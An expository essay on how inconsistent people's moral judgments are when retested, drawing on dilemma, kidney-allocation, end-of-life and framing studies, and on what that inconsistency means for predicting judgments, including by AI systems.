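# How the inconsistency of human moral judgment limits its prediction

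## What is predicted when a moral judgment is predicted

A moral judgment is a verdict about what someone ought to do, or about whether an act is right or wrong. Psychologists try to predict such judgments to test theories of how people reach them, and engineers try to predict them so that a machine can act as people would want it to. Both use a person's judgments about some cases to forecast that person's judgments about others. But people who answer the same moral question twice, a few days apart, sometimes contradict themselves. This inconsistency limits how often any forecast can be right, and it also makes it unclear what should be forecast.

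In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, a dilemma in which a visitor to a chemical plant notices poisonous gas leaking into a room with five workers. The workers will die unless she pushes a switch that sends the gas into a smaller room, where it will kill one worker instead. People rated whether she should push it on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for neither, and answered again about a week later. Suppose an invented participant, Ana, answers 3 on the first Monday, meaning that on balance the visitor should push the switch, and 5 on the second, meaning that on balance she should not. Ana has learned nothing new about the dilemma in between.

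Different forecasts of Ana's judgment need not conflict, because they can be about different things. The forecast "push" is right on the first Monday and wrong on the second. A forecast that she would favour pushing about half the time might be right about her in general without predicting her answer on either day. A friend might say that neither answer is what she really thinks, and that she would firmly choose a side after an evening with the problem.

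### Answers, dispositions and considered judgments

An *answer* is what a person says about a case on one occasion, in one wording and at one position in a series of questions. Ana gave two answers. Answers are the part of moral judgment that a researcher can observe directly.

A person's *disposition to answer* is how likely she would be to give each possible answer if someone could ask her about the same case repeatedly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) came fairly close to this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They showed people pairs of fictional kidney patients, asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a disposition of roughly 80 to 20, and that patient is her *most frequent answer*. A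 disposition always applies to a particular range of occasions, because a person's odds on weekday mornings may differ from her odds late at night.

Ana's *considered judgment* is the verdict she would reach if she were informed, calm and attentive and had reflected on the case. It may differ from her most frequent answer. She could say "push" nine times out of ten from habit and still decide against pushing once she had thought the case through.

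The *target* of a prediction is what it is scored against, such as a person's next answer or her considered judgment. A system can predict one target well and another badly, so the claim that it "predicts moral judgments" is incomplete unless the target is specified. The targets that differ most are what a person will say and what she would conclude on reflection.

### Rawls's conditions

The best-known account of considered judgment is in the philosopher John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls was looking for reasonable principles to settle conflicts of interest, and he proposed testing candidate principles against the verdicts that good judges give in good conditions.

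For Rawls, a competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows both the ordinary facts of the world and the particular facts of the case. She looks for reasons on both sides, will reconsider her opinion, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She can also imagine each of the conflicting interests as if it were her own. Rawls deliberately left out which principles she holds, because if accepting certain principles made someone competent, the verdicts of competent people could not be evidence for those principles.

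Even a competent judge has bad days, so Rawls set seven further conditions on the judgment itself:

1. The judge has nothing to fear from the verdict, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. She does not stand to gain from it personally.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult. Hypothetical cases do not count.
4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
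5. She feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable: competent judges have decided similar cases the same way at other times and places.
7. She reached it without consciously applying an ethical principle, since a principle cannot be tested fairly on verdicts that it produced.

The sixth condition applies directly to Ana. If competent judges decide a type of case "one way one day, and another the next", Rawls counts none of those verdicts as considered judgments. He required stability only "by and large" across the whole class of judges, so one person's wavering would not disqualify a verdict on which the others agree.

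Rawls could leave out such judgments because he was collecting evidence, and doubtful evidence is often best left out. Somebody who has to predict what people would want done with a scarce kidney cannot skip the difficult cases. Making stability part of the definition also stipulates that people have no considered judgment about a case on which they keep changing their minds, when that is open to argument. The third condition causes a different problem, because it excludes every made-up case, including the gas leak and the fictional kidney patients.

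Rawls gave a looser account in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it requires ability, opportunity and desire: the judge is reasonably well informed, she is not frightened or upset, and she has no stake in the result that would lead her away from the right decision. Rawls no longer required judgments to be stable or to concern actual conflicts, but he still required confidence, since he allowed himself to discard judgments made with hesitation.

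Joseph Raz objected to this in 1982, arguing that a lack of confidence makes a judgment likely to fall in the course of reflection but is no reason to discard it beforehand. The encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right commitments who still feels somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in that feeling. A confidence rule would remove the judgments that reflection might have strengthened. It would probably also remove many of the cases on which people waver, which would bring back part of the stability condition.

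For prediction, then, it makes sense to keep ability, opportunity and desire, add reflection, and drop the demands for confidence, stability and real cases. A more important departure from Rawls is that he sorted verdicts people had already given, while a considered judgment in the predictive sense is one a person *would* give, even if she never has. This makes such judgments useful for new cases but also hard to check.

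How much reflection is enough remains an open question. Rawls treated considered judgments as only the starting point of a longer process, *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her judgments and principles to each other until they agree. A judgment that passed all his tests for a considered judgment could still change during this process.

### Two measures of repetition

*Retest agreement* is the share of cases in which a person gives the same answer on two occasions. *Retest correlation*, also called test-retest reliability, is the correlation between ratings given on two occasions. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the cases rated relatively high the first time are also rated relatively high the second time. The two measures can give very different results. In the table, Ana and a second fictional person, Ben, rate six dilemmas on the seven-point scale. A rating below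 4 means that the agent should act, and a rating above 4 means that the agent should not. The gas leak is case 3.

| Case | Ana, first day | Ana, second day | Ben, first day | Ben, second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Every one of Ana's ratings went up by exactly two points. The cases kept their places relative to each other, so her retest correlation is a perfect 1. Yet her verdict flipped on cases 3, 4 and 5, which puts her retest agreement at 50%. Ben thinks that nobody should act in any of the six cases, and he thinks so on both days, so his agreement is 100%. But the strength of his disapproval moves around without any pattern from one day to the next, and his correlation is 0. (These figures count two ratings as the same answer if they fall on the same side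 of 4. If only identical ratings count, Ana's agreement is zero and Ben's is four out of six. Anyone who reports an agreement figure has to say which rule they used.)

A milder version appears in real data. Researchers often compute the correlation across many people for a single case, instead of across cases for a single person, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for each of their dilemmas. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. In another, a mother hiding from soldiers could smother her crying baby to save the rest of the group. Judgments about the mother look steadier by correlation (0.74, against 0.61 for the surgeon), even though more people switched sides on her case (12%, against 8%). A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that most people condemn the surgeon outright, so their ratings bunch together at one end, and such a narrow spread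 can lower the correlation.

Agreement is the natural measure for predicting verdicts, and correlation for predicting ratings. Psychometricians often treat a correlation of 0.70 as adequate by convention, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong find it hard to say what a lower correlation would imply about whether to trust a moral judgment.

### Four sources of change

Ana's switch from 3 to 5 might have been chance. If the reasons on each side look about equally strong to her, something too small to trace may decide her answer each time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature of a patient, and found that people were least consistent when choosing between patients whose weighted totals were close. Accidental responses explain little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants could confirm or change each choice before moving on, and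 they changed it in fewer than 2% of trials.

Answers can also change because of a *framing effect*, caused by wording or presentation that leaves the facts of the case unchanged, or an *order effect*, caused by which cases a person judged earlier. Neither is likely to explain Ana's answers, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong kept each person's dilemmas in the same order in the first two rounds and changed only the characters' names. In the kidney studies, however, the researchers shuffled the layout to stop people from recognising the repeated pairs, so presentation may have caused some of the change they recorded.

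Or Ana may have been in a temporary state, such as being tired, in a bad mood or drunk. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, drink and a smelly bin next to the computer as possible causes. They cite research for and against each, but measured none of them.

Finally, Ana may have changed her mind for reasons, perhaps because she went on thinking about the gas leak on the Wednesday or argued about it with a colleague. Such a change ought to last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought people back for a third round. Those who had changed their answer between the first two rounds were more likely than the others to change it again. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any of the dilemmas through thought or discussion, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People are not very good at reporting why they think what they do, so the test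 is far from conclusive, but it gives little support to the idea that reasons caused most of the changes.

For a predictor, as opposed to a moral philosopher, *noise* is variation in answers that the available information cannot account for, and the *stable signal* is the part of a person's answers that repeats across occasions. An order effect is noise if the predictor does not know the order of the questions, but may be perfectly predictable otherwise. The change caused by Ana's argument with her colleague is noise to anyone who never hears about the argument, though nobody would call the change an error on her part.

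People expect reasons for a change of moral judgment, but not for every change of preference. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next owes nobody an explanation, whereas someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday can expect to be asked for one. They argue that two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Without an independent way to tell which one is correct, there is no ground for trusting either. The situation resembles a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that Ana cannot dismiss the other party as less competent, because she is both parties. A change made for a good reason is welcome because the reason favours the later verdict over the earlier one, which a shuffled page or a bad night's sleep does not do.

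This is usually true, but not always. Someone may give up a sound view because of a bad argument, or correct a verdict she gave in anger once she is calm. It can also be very hard to tell which sort of change has taken place. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed about 400 people through three to five sessions of choices about which patient should get a kidney, and found that some came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether these people were getting tired and taking less care, which would make their earlier choices the better guide, or working out what they cared about, which would make the later ones better.

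### Whether there is something to be right about

Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that medical resources should be shared equitably among hospitals, and the next day that they should go wherever they allow the most patients to be treated. Nothing relevant has changed. They write that we would not know which policy the doctor really prefers, "if either".

No single fixed forecast can match both of the doctor's answers, so accuracy has a *ceiling*, the highest score that any predictor could reach against a given target with given information. A different problem is whether either answer is the doctor's own judgment. The doctor may have a considered judgment that is hard to find out, in which case more questions or better methods would help. Or the matter may be *indeterminate*, meaning that no fact settles which verdict is the doctor's own. In that case there is nothing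 for a prediction of the doctor's considered judgment to get right, however good the predictor is.

Both problems matter for AI systems that are supposed to act on what people would want. Such a system will face cases that nobody foresaw, where it has to extrapolate from the answers it has on record. Boerstler and colleagues complain that these answers nearly always come from surveys that ask each person only once. The system can then treat a passing mood on the day of the survey as a settled value.

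Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, argued that building AI to decide as a human would is a promising route to safety only if the AI imitates *slow* judgments, the ones people reach through careful reasoning, research and discussion. Slow judgments are hard to collect because a single one can take hours, so the researchers tried using quick judgments to help predict slower ones. They used questions of fact rather than morals, and allowed a few minutes for the slower judgments. Their dataset was poorly suited to testing the approach, because the extra time improved people's accuracy less than expected and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise.

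## How often people change their answer to the same case

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one earlier study that had directly addressed how steady moral judgments are. They recruited 461 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave them six dilemmas in which someone could save several people by causing the death of one. Three of these were the gas leak, the surgeon and the crying baby. In the other three, a man on a pier could lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards a sixth, a man on a footbridge could push a stranger into the path of a runaway railroad car to save five people on the track, and a hostage could cut a fellow hostage's throat so that a guard would help the rest escape. After dropouts and failed attention tests, 288 people remained who had judged the dilemmas twice, and 241 of them also gave usable answers in a third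 round. The rounds were 6–8 days apart.

The table compares the first two rounds. "Crossed" means a person's answer moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, and "on or off" means it moved to or from the midpoint, which stood for "neither".

| Dilemma | Retest correlation | Crossed | On or off | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.61 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 10% | 12% | 22% |
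| Crying baby | 0.74 | 12% | 14% | 26% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| Hostages | 0.66 | 16% | 13% | 29% |
| Gas leak | 0.55 | 20% | 15% | 35% |
| Average | 0.66 | 14% | 11% | 25% |

About a quarter of verdicts changed within a week. Slightly fewer changed between the second and third rounds, when 12% crossed the midpoint and 9% moved on or off it. The average retest correlation rose to 0.74.

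A quarter is the right figure only if "neither" counts as a verdict of its own. Otherwise it is one in seven. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also concede that someone who answers 3 or 5 may be basically undecided, in which case some of the crossings were not real reversals either. But the average crossing covered 3.6 points, when the shortest possible one covers two, so many of these people were not just hovering around the midpoint. On the surgeon dilemma the average was 4.6 points out of a possible six. Most people find that case easy, and a leap of that size looks less like wavering than like a mistake, perhaps about the scale, on which a low number meant that the surgeon *should* kill the patient. (This is a guess. Nobody asked the people concerned.)

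The crossings were spread across many participants. Over the six dilemmas, 46% of people never crossed the midpoint, 33% crossed it on one dilemma and 21% on two or more. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of crossing on every dilemma, the figures would have been about 40%, 39% and 20%. Some people must therefore be steadier than others, but only slightly.

It is less clear why the correlation went up. Almost none of the rise came from the least consistent people dropping out before the third round, because the first-to-second correlation was 0.67 for the 241 people who stayed to the end, according to a master's thesis on the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020). People may have settled on a view, grown used to the scale, or begun to remember their earlier answers. The margins of error also overlap, so part of the rise may be chance.

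### Other moral questions

In the one earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues asked 122 adults to judge, yes or no, whether the sacrifice was appropriate in each of five dilemmas, and again at least eight days later. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.66, the same as in the later study. Helzer and colleagues took this as a sign that people are highly consistent.

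The match is partly a coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the five dilemmas before comparing sessions. Someone who switches from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another has the same average both times. The averages therefore hide some of the switching, and answers to single dilemmas were probably less steady than 0.66 suggests. Averages are good enough for finding out who generally favours saving the greater number, which was what Helzer and colleagues cared about, but people can keep their place relative to others on that question while changing their verdicts on particular cases. Predicting what a person will say about the gas leak requires their answers to single dilemmas.

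Dilemmas of this kind are designed to set one moral concern against another, so people might change their answers to them more often than to ordinary moral questions. Rehren expected this and checked it against three datasets from questionnaires that ask how far people agree with general moral statements. Graham and colleagues (2011) and Hatemi and colleagues (2019) used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which includes statements such as that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Curry and colleagues (2019) used both that questionnaire and another about cooperation, with statements such as that you have an obligation to help those who have helped you. The ranges below are across dilemmas or across areas of morality, such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

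| Judgments | People | Gap | Retest correlation | Crossed midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas | 288 | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 | 8–20% |
| Moral foundations (Graham) | 123 | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 | not reported |
| Moral foundations (Curry) | 137 | 1 month | 0.46–0.75 | not reported |
| Cooperation (Curry) | 137 | 1 month | 0.66–0.87 | not reported |
| Moral foundations (Hatemi) | 127 | 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 | 13–20% |
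| Moral foundations (Hatemi) | 127 | 1 year | 0.73–0.83 | 10–15% |

The dilemmas are not unusual in how consistently people answer them when retested, and neither are older tests in the tradition of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Those tests grade people's level of moral reasoning and have retest correlations of between 0.44 and 0.72.

The length of the gap seems to matter surprisingly little in the table. People reversed their view of a general statement about as often over two and a half years as they reversed their verdict on a dilemma over a week. If moral views mostly changed gradually, the longer gap should have produced far more reversals. This is weak evidence because the questions and the people were different, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency is already present after a few days.

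### Did people have reasons?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested in three ways whether people had changed their verdicts for reasons.

The first test was whether the changes lasted into the third round, as reasoned changes should. The odds of crossing the midpoint on a dilemma between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for people who had crossed it between the first and second as for people who had not.

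The inference is weaker than it looks because people who are close to indifferent also change their answers repeatedly, and the same sample can include others who have been permanently persuaded. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who judge one dilemma three times, 20 find the two sides evenly balanced and effectively answer at random each time. The other 80 have firm views, but four of them change their minds permanently because of an argument between the first and second rounds, and another four do so between the second and third.

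Between the first two rounds, ten coin-tossers and four converts change sides, which makes 14 people, as in the real study. Five of these 14 change again, all coin-tossers, so the odds of a second change are 5 to 9. Of the 86 people who did not change at first, nine change later (five coin-tossers and four new converts), so their odds are 9 to 77. The first odds are 4.75 times the second, close to the ratio of 4.94 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, yet more than a quarter of the changes in the example were reasoned and permanent. The comparison is rough, because their statistical model also allowed for differences between people and between dilemmas. But a high ratio shows only that some of the people who changed were waverers, not how many of the changes were theirs.

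It also doesn't show whether people who change their answer have changed their view. The coin-tossers in the example gave different answers even though they believed throughout that the two sides of the dilemma were evenly balanced.

The direction of the changes is more informative because it helps separate temporary fluctuations from lasting changes. Rehren found that when a rating moved by one point in one interval, it tended to move by about 0.4 points the opposite way in the other (the slope was −0.39). If each rating were a fixed attitude plus a random fluctuation, *e*, independent each time, the first change would be *e*₂ − *e*₁ and the second would be *e*₃ − *e*₂. The second-round fluctuation, *e*₂, enters both changes with opposite signs and makes up half the variance of each, so the slope would be −0.5. If all changes were permanent and unrelated to each other, the slope would be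 0. With a mixture of the two, the permanent share of the variance in the changes is 1 minus twice the size of the slope, or 1 − 0.78, which is about a fifth.

This estimate assumes that the fluctuations were equally large in all three rounds, which the rising correlation makes doubtful. But it does pass a simple check. More of the change should be permanent when the gaps are years instead of days, as they were in Hatemi and colleagues' questionnaire data, and the slope there was −0.32, which implies a permanent share of about 36%. The permanent share doesn't measure how much of the change came from reasoning, because people can change their answer permanently without reasoning, or forget a good reason within a week.

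The second test examined whether more reflective people change their answers more often, as they should if reflection causes the changes. Participants filled in one questionnaire about how willing they are to reconsider their opinions and another about how much they enjoy thinking, and they solved a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. None of the three scores predicted whether a person's ratings would change, though people who enjoyed thinking were slightly more likely to cross the midpoint and people who did well on the puzzles were slightly less likely to. The enjoyment questionnaire was also unreliable, since answers to its five items were only weakly correlated. Even with better questionnaires, the test would be indirect, because a reflective person may have thought the case through properly the first time and have nothing to revise.

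The third test used participants' self-reports, which accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Nearly half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between rounds, but most of them reported no change of mind. Some who did report one had not changed any of their ratings.

None of the three tests is strong, but their results agree with each other and with the slope, so most of the changes were probably temporary. Experiments that make people reflect between rounds can test the role of reasons more directly.

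### Choosing between kidney patients

Two or three answers per person are too few to reveal anyone's disposition. Boerstler and colleagues collected many more in two studies, with 19 and 52 people in the final analysis. Each person saw the same six pairs of patients up to ten times in the first study and up to 20 times in the second. In each study, three pairs were meant to be easy and three were meant to be hard. Over 99% of all choices in the easy pairs went to the same patient.

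In the second study, people gave their own most frequent answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the hard pairs. On the hard pairs, some people never changed their answer, while others split their choices evenly. Only five of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six pairs. The hard pairs in the first study turned out to be easier than planned, and people gave their most frequent answer to them 90–95% of the time.

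The number of features to compare does not by itself explain why some pairs were hard. The patients in one easy pair also differed on all five features, but one patient was better on nearly all of them. On all three hard pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so rushing does not explain the inconsistency. On one of these pairs, they took nearly 14 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9 seconds when they gave it.

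Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, predictions for the same person in different sessions matched on 80% of pairs, and predictions for different people matched on 73%. This gap is an unfair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were fitted to all of their sessions, while the models of one person's separate sessions were fitted to only 60 choices each. When the researchers simulated a decision-maker who followed fixed rules without exception, predictions from separate sessions still matched on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent self-disagreement comes from the method.

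Keswani and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analysed the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each had 60 choices, including six repeated pairs that appeared twice per session. The patients now had eight features, such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life the transplant would add and how many violent crimes they had committed.

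The researchers designed the repeated pairs to vary in difficulty. In the two simplest, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. In the two most complicated, each patient was better on four. In one of these, a patient with two dependent children and no criminal record would gain ten years of life, while a patient with four children and two past crimes would gain 15. The other features, such as time on the waiting list, were also split between the two patients.

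Their headline result is that "response instability" ranged from about 6% for the simplest pairs to 20% for the hardest. For person *i* and pair *S*, they define stability as

RS(*S*; *i*) = (times *i* gave her most frequent answer to *S*) ÷ (times *i* saw *S*),

and instability is 1 minus this number. It can never exceed 50%, since nobody can depart from her most frequent answer more than half the time.

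The 6–20% that Keswani and colleagues describe as how often people change their response is the rate at which people depart from their usual choice. Two answers from the same person disagree more often than that. A person who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time gives different answers on two occasions if she departs on exactly one of them, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. For a group that departs 20% of the time on average, the rate of disagreement lies between 20% and 32%. It is 20% if some people choose between the two options at random and the rest never vary, and 32% if everyone departs equally often. The rate for the hardest kidney choices is therefore roughly similar to the rate for the gas leak case, and the rate for the easiest ones is close to that for the surgeon case.

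Few repetitions also make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who completed three sessions saw each pair only six times. If she chose at random every time, she would still usually pick one patient more often by luck. Her most frequent answer would make up about 66% of her choices on average, so her measured instability would be 34% instead of 50%. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured 6–20%.

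As in the earlier kidney studies, people were less consistent on close calls. Instability was also greater for people who weighed many features and, more weakly, for people who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is not just "random noise" but has to do with people's mental processes. It could be both, however. If chance shifts every judgment slightly, it will change the answers to close calls but not to clear ones, which would produce the same link with difficulty. It could also produce the link with response time, since people tend to take longer over close calls. These findings show where people are inconsistent, but not whether anything other than chance determines which answer they give.

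### Steady and unsteady people

Keswani and colleagues also examined whether people changed how they decide, as well as what they choose. They fitted a model to each session and measured how much the models of successive sessions agreed, correcting for chance agreement. They then divided the participants into four groups, splitting them at the median on this measure and again at the median on the stability of their answers.

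| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of their choices | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | Began with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with similar weights |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | Used the most features, with weights that shifted from session to session |

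The group sizes show that the two kinds of instability usually occur together, but not how common instability is, because a split at the median puts half of the participants on the unsteady side however steady they are. People with unsteady answers and changing models answered faster than those whose answers varied while their models stayed the same, which might mean that the faster group took less care.

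These differences affected how well a machine could predict people's choices. The researchers trained two kinds of small neural network separately on each person's choices and tested them on choices held back from training. The error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for people who were steady in both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early, small language model, on everyone's choices together. It predicted every group less accurately than the personal models did, and the gap between the steadiest and the least steady people shrank to 5 points.

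Predictions also got worse with time. For one kind of personal network, trained only on the first session, the error rate started at about 14% for the steadiest people and 24% for the least steady, then rose faster for the least steady. This is consistent with a change in how they decided, since fluctuation alone would hurt predictions equally no matter how much time had passed.

However, part of the gap comes from how people were grouped. A person counted as changing when a model of one session predicted the choices of another model badly, so we would expect models to predict that person badly. People who weigh many features are also harder to learn from 60 choices, even if they are perfectly consistent. The results show that people counted as changing are harder to predict, but not how much of the difficulty is due to their changing.

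### Patients' wishes about their own care

People are also inconsistent about questions that mainly concern themselves. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. Researchers asked patients at least twice, for example, whether they would want resuscitation, where they would prefer to die, or whether living longer mattered more to them than comfort. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer.

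This sounds much worse than one verdict in seven or one in four partly because the review counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer at least once during the study, and some studies asked up to seven times. Suppose a person departs from her usual answer 12% of the time, roughly as in the hard kidney choices. She has a 21% chance of giving different answers if asked twice, and a 59% chance of changing at least once if asked seven times. Among the better studies in the review, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Murali and colleagues note that earlier reviews had called such preferences stable based on studies that asked only twice, a short time apart.

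Consistency also depends on the kind of question. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people answered questions up to three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about how important it was to extend their life, while at least 80% were consistent about each of five other aims, including being comfortable and staying independent. The group was also most divided about extending life, just as the kidney pairs on which individuals changed their answers were the ones that divided people.

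Seriously ill patients have better reasons to change their answers than people who judge the same fictional gas leak twice. Their health may have worsened, or they may have learned that their disease is incurable, and several of the studies linked changes in patients' wishes to such developments. The comparison therefore does not show whether moral judgments are more or less stable than other preferences, but it is good evidence that inconsistency is not peculiar to moral judgment.

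### Are the figures too low or too high?

People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to look consistent, which would make the measured rates of change too low. The dilemma study changed the characters' names, but people may still have recognised a scenario as fairly memorable as one where a man can lure a shark towards a lone swimmer. Memory is much less of a problem in the kidney studies, where each repeated pair was mixed in with dozens of similar ones, although shuffling the layout may itself have changed some answers.

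Dropout, like memory, probably makes people look more consistent than they are. Only about a third of the people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study completed enough sessions to be counted, and those who kept coming back may well be more careful than the rest.

Inattention would make the rates too high, because careless answers can differ for reasons unrelated to moral judgment. In the dilemma study, the attention check was a passage that looked like another dilemma but ended by telling people which answer to select. Of the 356 people who returned for the second round, 68 failed the check, although the researchers had already excluded everyone who failed it in the first. Passing once therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will read carefully the next time, and some of the 288 people who passed twice must have skimmed at least one dilemma.

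Random clicking explains little of the inconsistency in the kidney choices. Someone who clicks at random will pick the obviously worse patient half the time. Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their usual answer on the easy pairs in at most 1% of cases, so no more than about 2% of their answers can have been random clicks, far too few to explain the 12–14% rate of departures on the hard pairs. Leaving out quick answers did not raise stability either. It averaged 93% over all six pairs with every answer included and 92% with only those that took nine seconds or longer. People may still have read the hard pairs less thoroughly than they deserved. The dilemma study had no case easy enough for the same test.

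The effect of using invented cases is harder to judge. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong consider the possibility that real moral judgments are very stable and that surveys fail to capture this because participants may not take a far-fetched story seriously. A doctor choosing between two actual patients has more reason to think carefully than a survey participant does, and she has professional rules to guide her. But she may also be exhausted or under pressure from a family. None of these studies followed people making real decisions, so real judgments could be more or less stable than the studies found.

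The choice of cases probably matters more than any of this. Keswani and colleagues used a pilot study to choose their repeated pairs, including some that divided people, and philosophers designed the dilemmas to be difficult. Nobody has drawn a random sample of the moral questions people face in ordinary life, most of which are presumably as easy as the pairs on which participants hardly ever changed their answer. The rate at which people contradict themselves is close to zero for cases they find clear, and commonly between one in ten and one in three for cases that divide them.

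## How order, wording and mood move answers

Some people contradict themselves even when researchers repeat a question almost word for word. But changing how a question describes the options, or which question comes before it, can push many people's answers in the same direction, and psychologists have long suspected that mood can too. If Ana approves of an act when a survey describes it as saving five people but condemns it when the survey describes it as killing one, at most one of her answers can match her considered judgment.

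### What group averages hide

Most experiments on these influences use a *between-subjects* design, in which each participant sees only one version of the question. Researchers assign the versions at random, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the version must be the cause. In a *within-subjects* design, each participant answers both versions. Only this design can show how many individuals change their answers, because many changes in opposite directions may cancel out and leave only a small difference between groups.

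Suppose 100 people judge whether someone should turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. One version of the question describes each option by who will be saved, and the other version describes each by who will die.

| How they would answer | People |
|---|---|
| Approve in both versions | 35 |
| Approve only in the "saved" version | 20 |
| Approve only in the "death" version | 15 |
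| Disapprove in both versions | 30 |

The "saved" version gets 55 approvals and the "death" version gets 50. A between-subjects experiment would need about 3,000 participants to detect such a small gap reliably, and might well report that wording makes no difference. Yet 35 of the 100 people would answer the two versions differently. (The 15 who approve only in the "death" version need not be confused. That version also points out that doing nothing will kill five people.)

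Group averages set upper and lower limits on how many people answer the two versions differently. If a share *p* approves in one version and a share *q* in the other, the share whose answers differ is at least the gap between *p* and *q*, and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*. In the example, that share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

Within-subjects experiments have to separate the effect of the wording from ordinary inconsistency. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest study, 14% of verdicts switched sides without any reframing, so some of the 35 people might have changed their answer anyway. A fair test needs a comparison group that answers the same version twice. As in retest studies, people may also repeat their first answer because they remember it, which would hide some of the changes.

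Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect on the same people. They argue that experiments that compare separate groups cannot, on their own, accurately measure the size of framing effects or settle whether moral judgments are reliable. They conclude only that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgments. Within-subjects experiments like theirs are still uncommon. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, found 19 articles with within-subjects results on one common type of framing, and 86 that compared separate groups.

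### Wording

The type of framing that McDonald and colleagues reviewed describes the same outcomes either positively, as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. The best-known example is the *disease problem*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In it, the United States is preparing for a disease that will kill 600 people if nothing is done. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

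The two groups had the same options, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. But 72% chose the certain outcome when it was described as 200 people being saved, and only 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying. With a gap of 50 points, at least half of the people in such a population would choose differently depending on the wording.

Some researchers object that the two versions convey slightly different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and a reader could take it to mean *at least* 200. An online literature review, *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, notes that framing effects on other topics have disappeared when experimenters described the problem more fully. If people understood the versions differently, their answers need not conflict. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics have to argue this separately for each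 pair of versions.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested how wording and order affect people's answers to dilemmas about killing one group to save another. In the "death" version of the trolley case, throwing the switch would result in the death of the one person on the side track, and doing nothing would result in the deaths of the five people on the main track. In the "saved" version, throwing the switch would save the five, and doing nothing would save the one. People were more willing to throw the switch in the "saved" version. Across the whole set of dilemmas, however, the effects of wording and order were not always large and sometimes did not appear.

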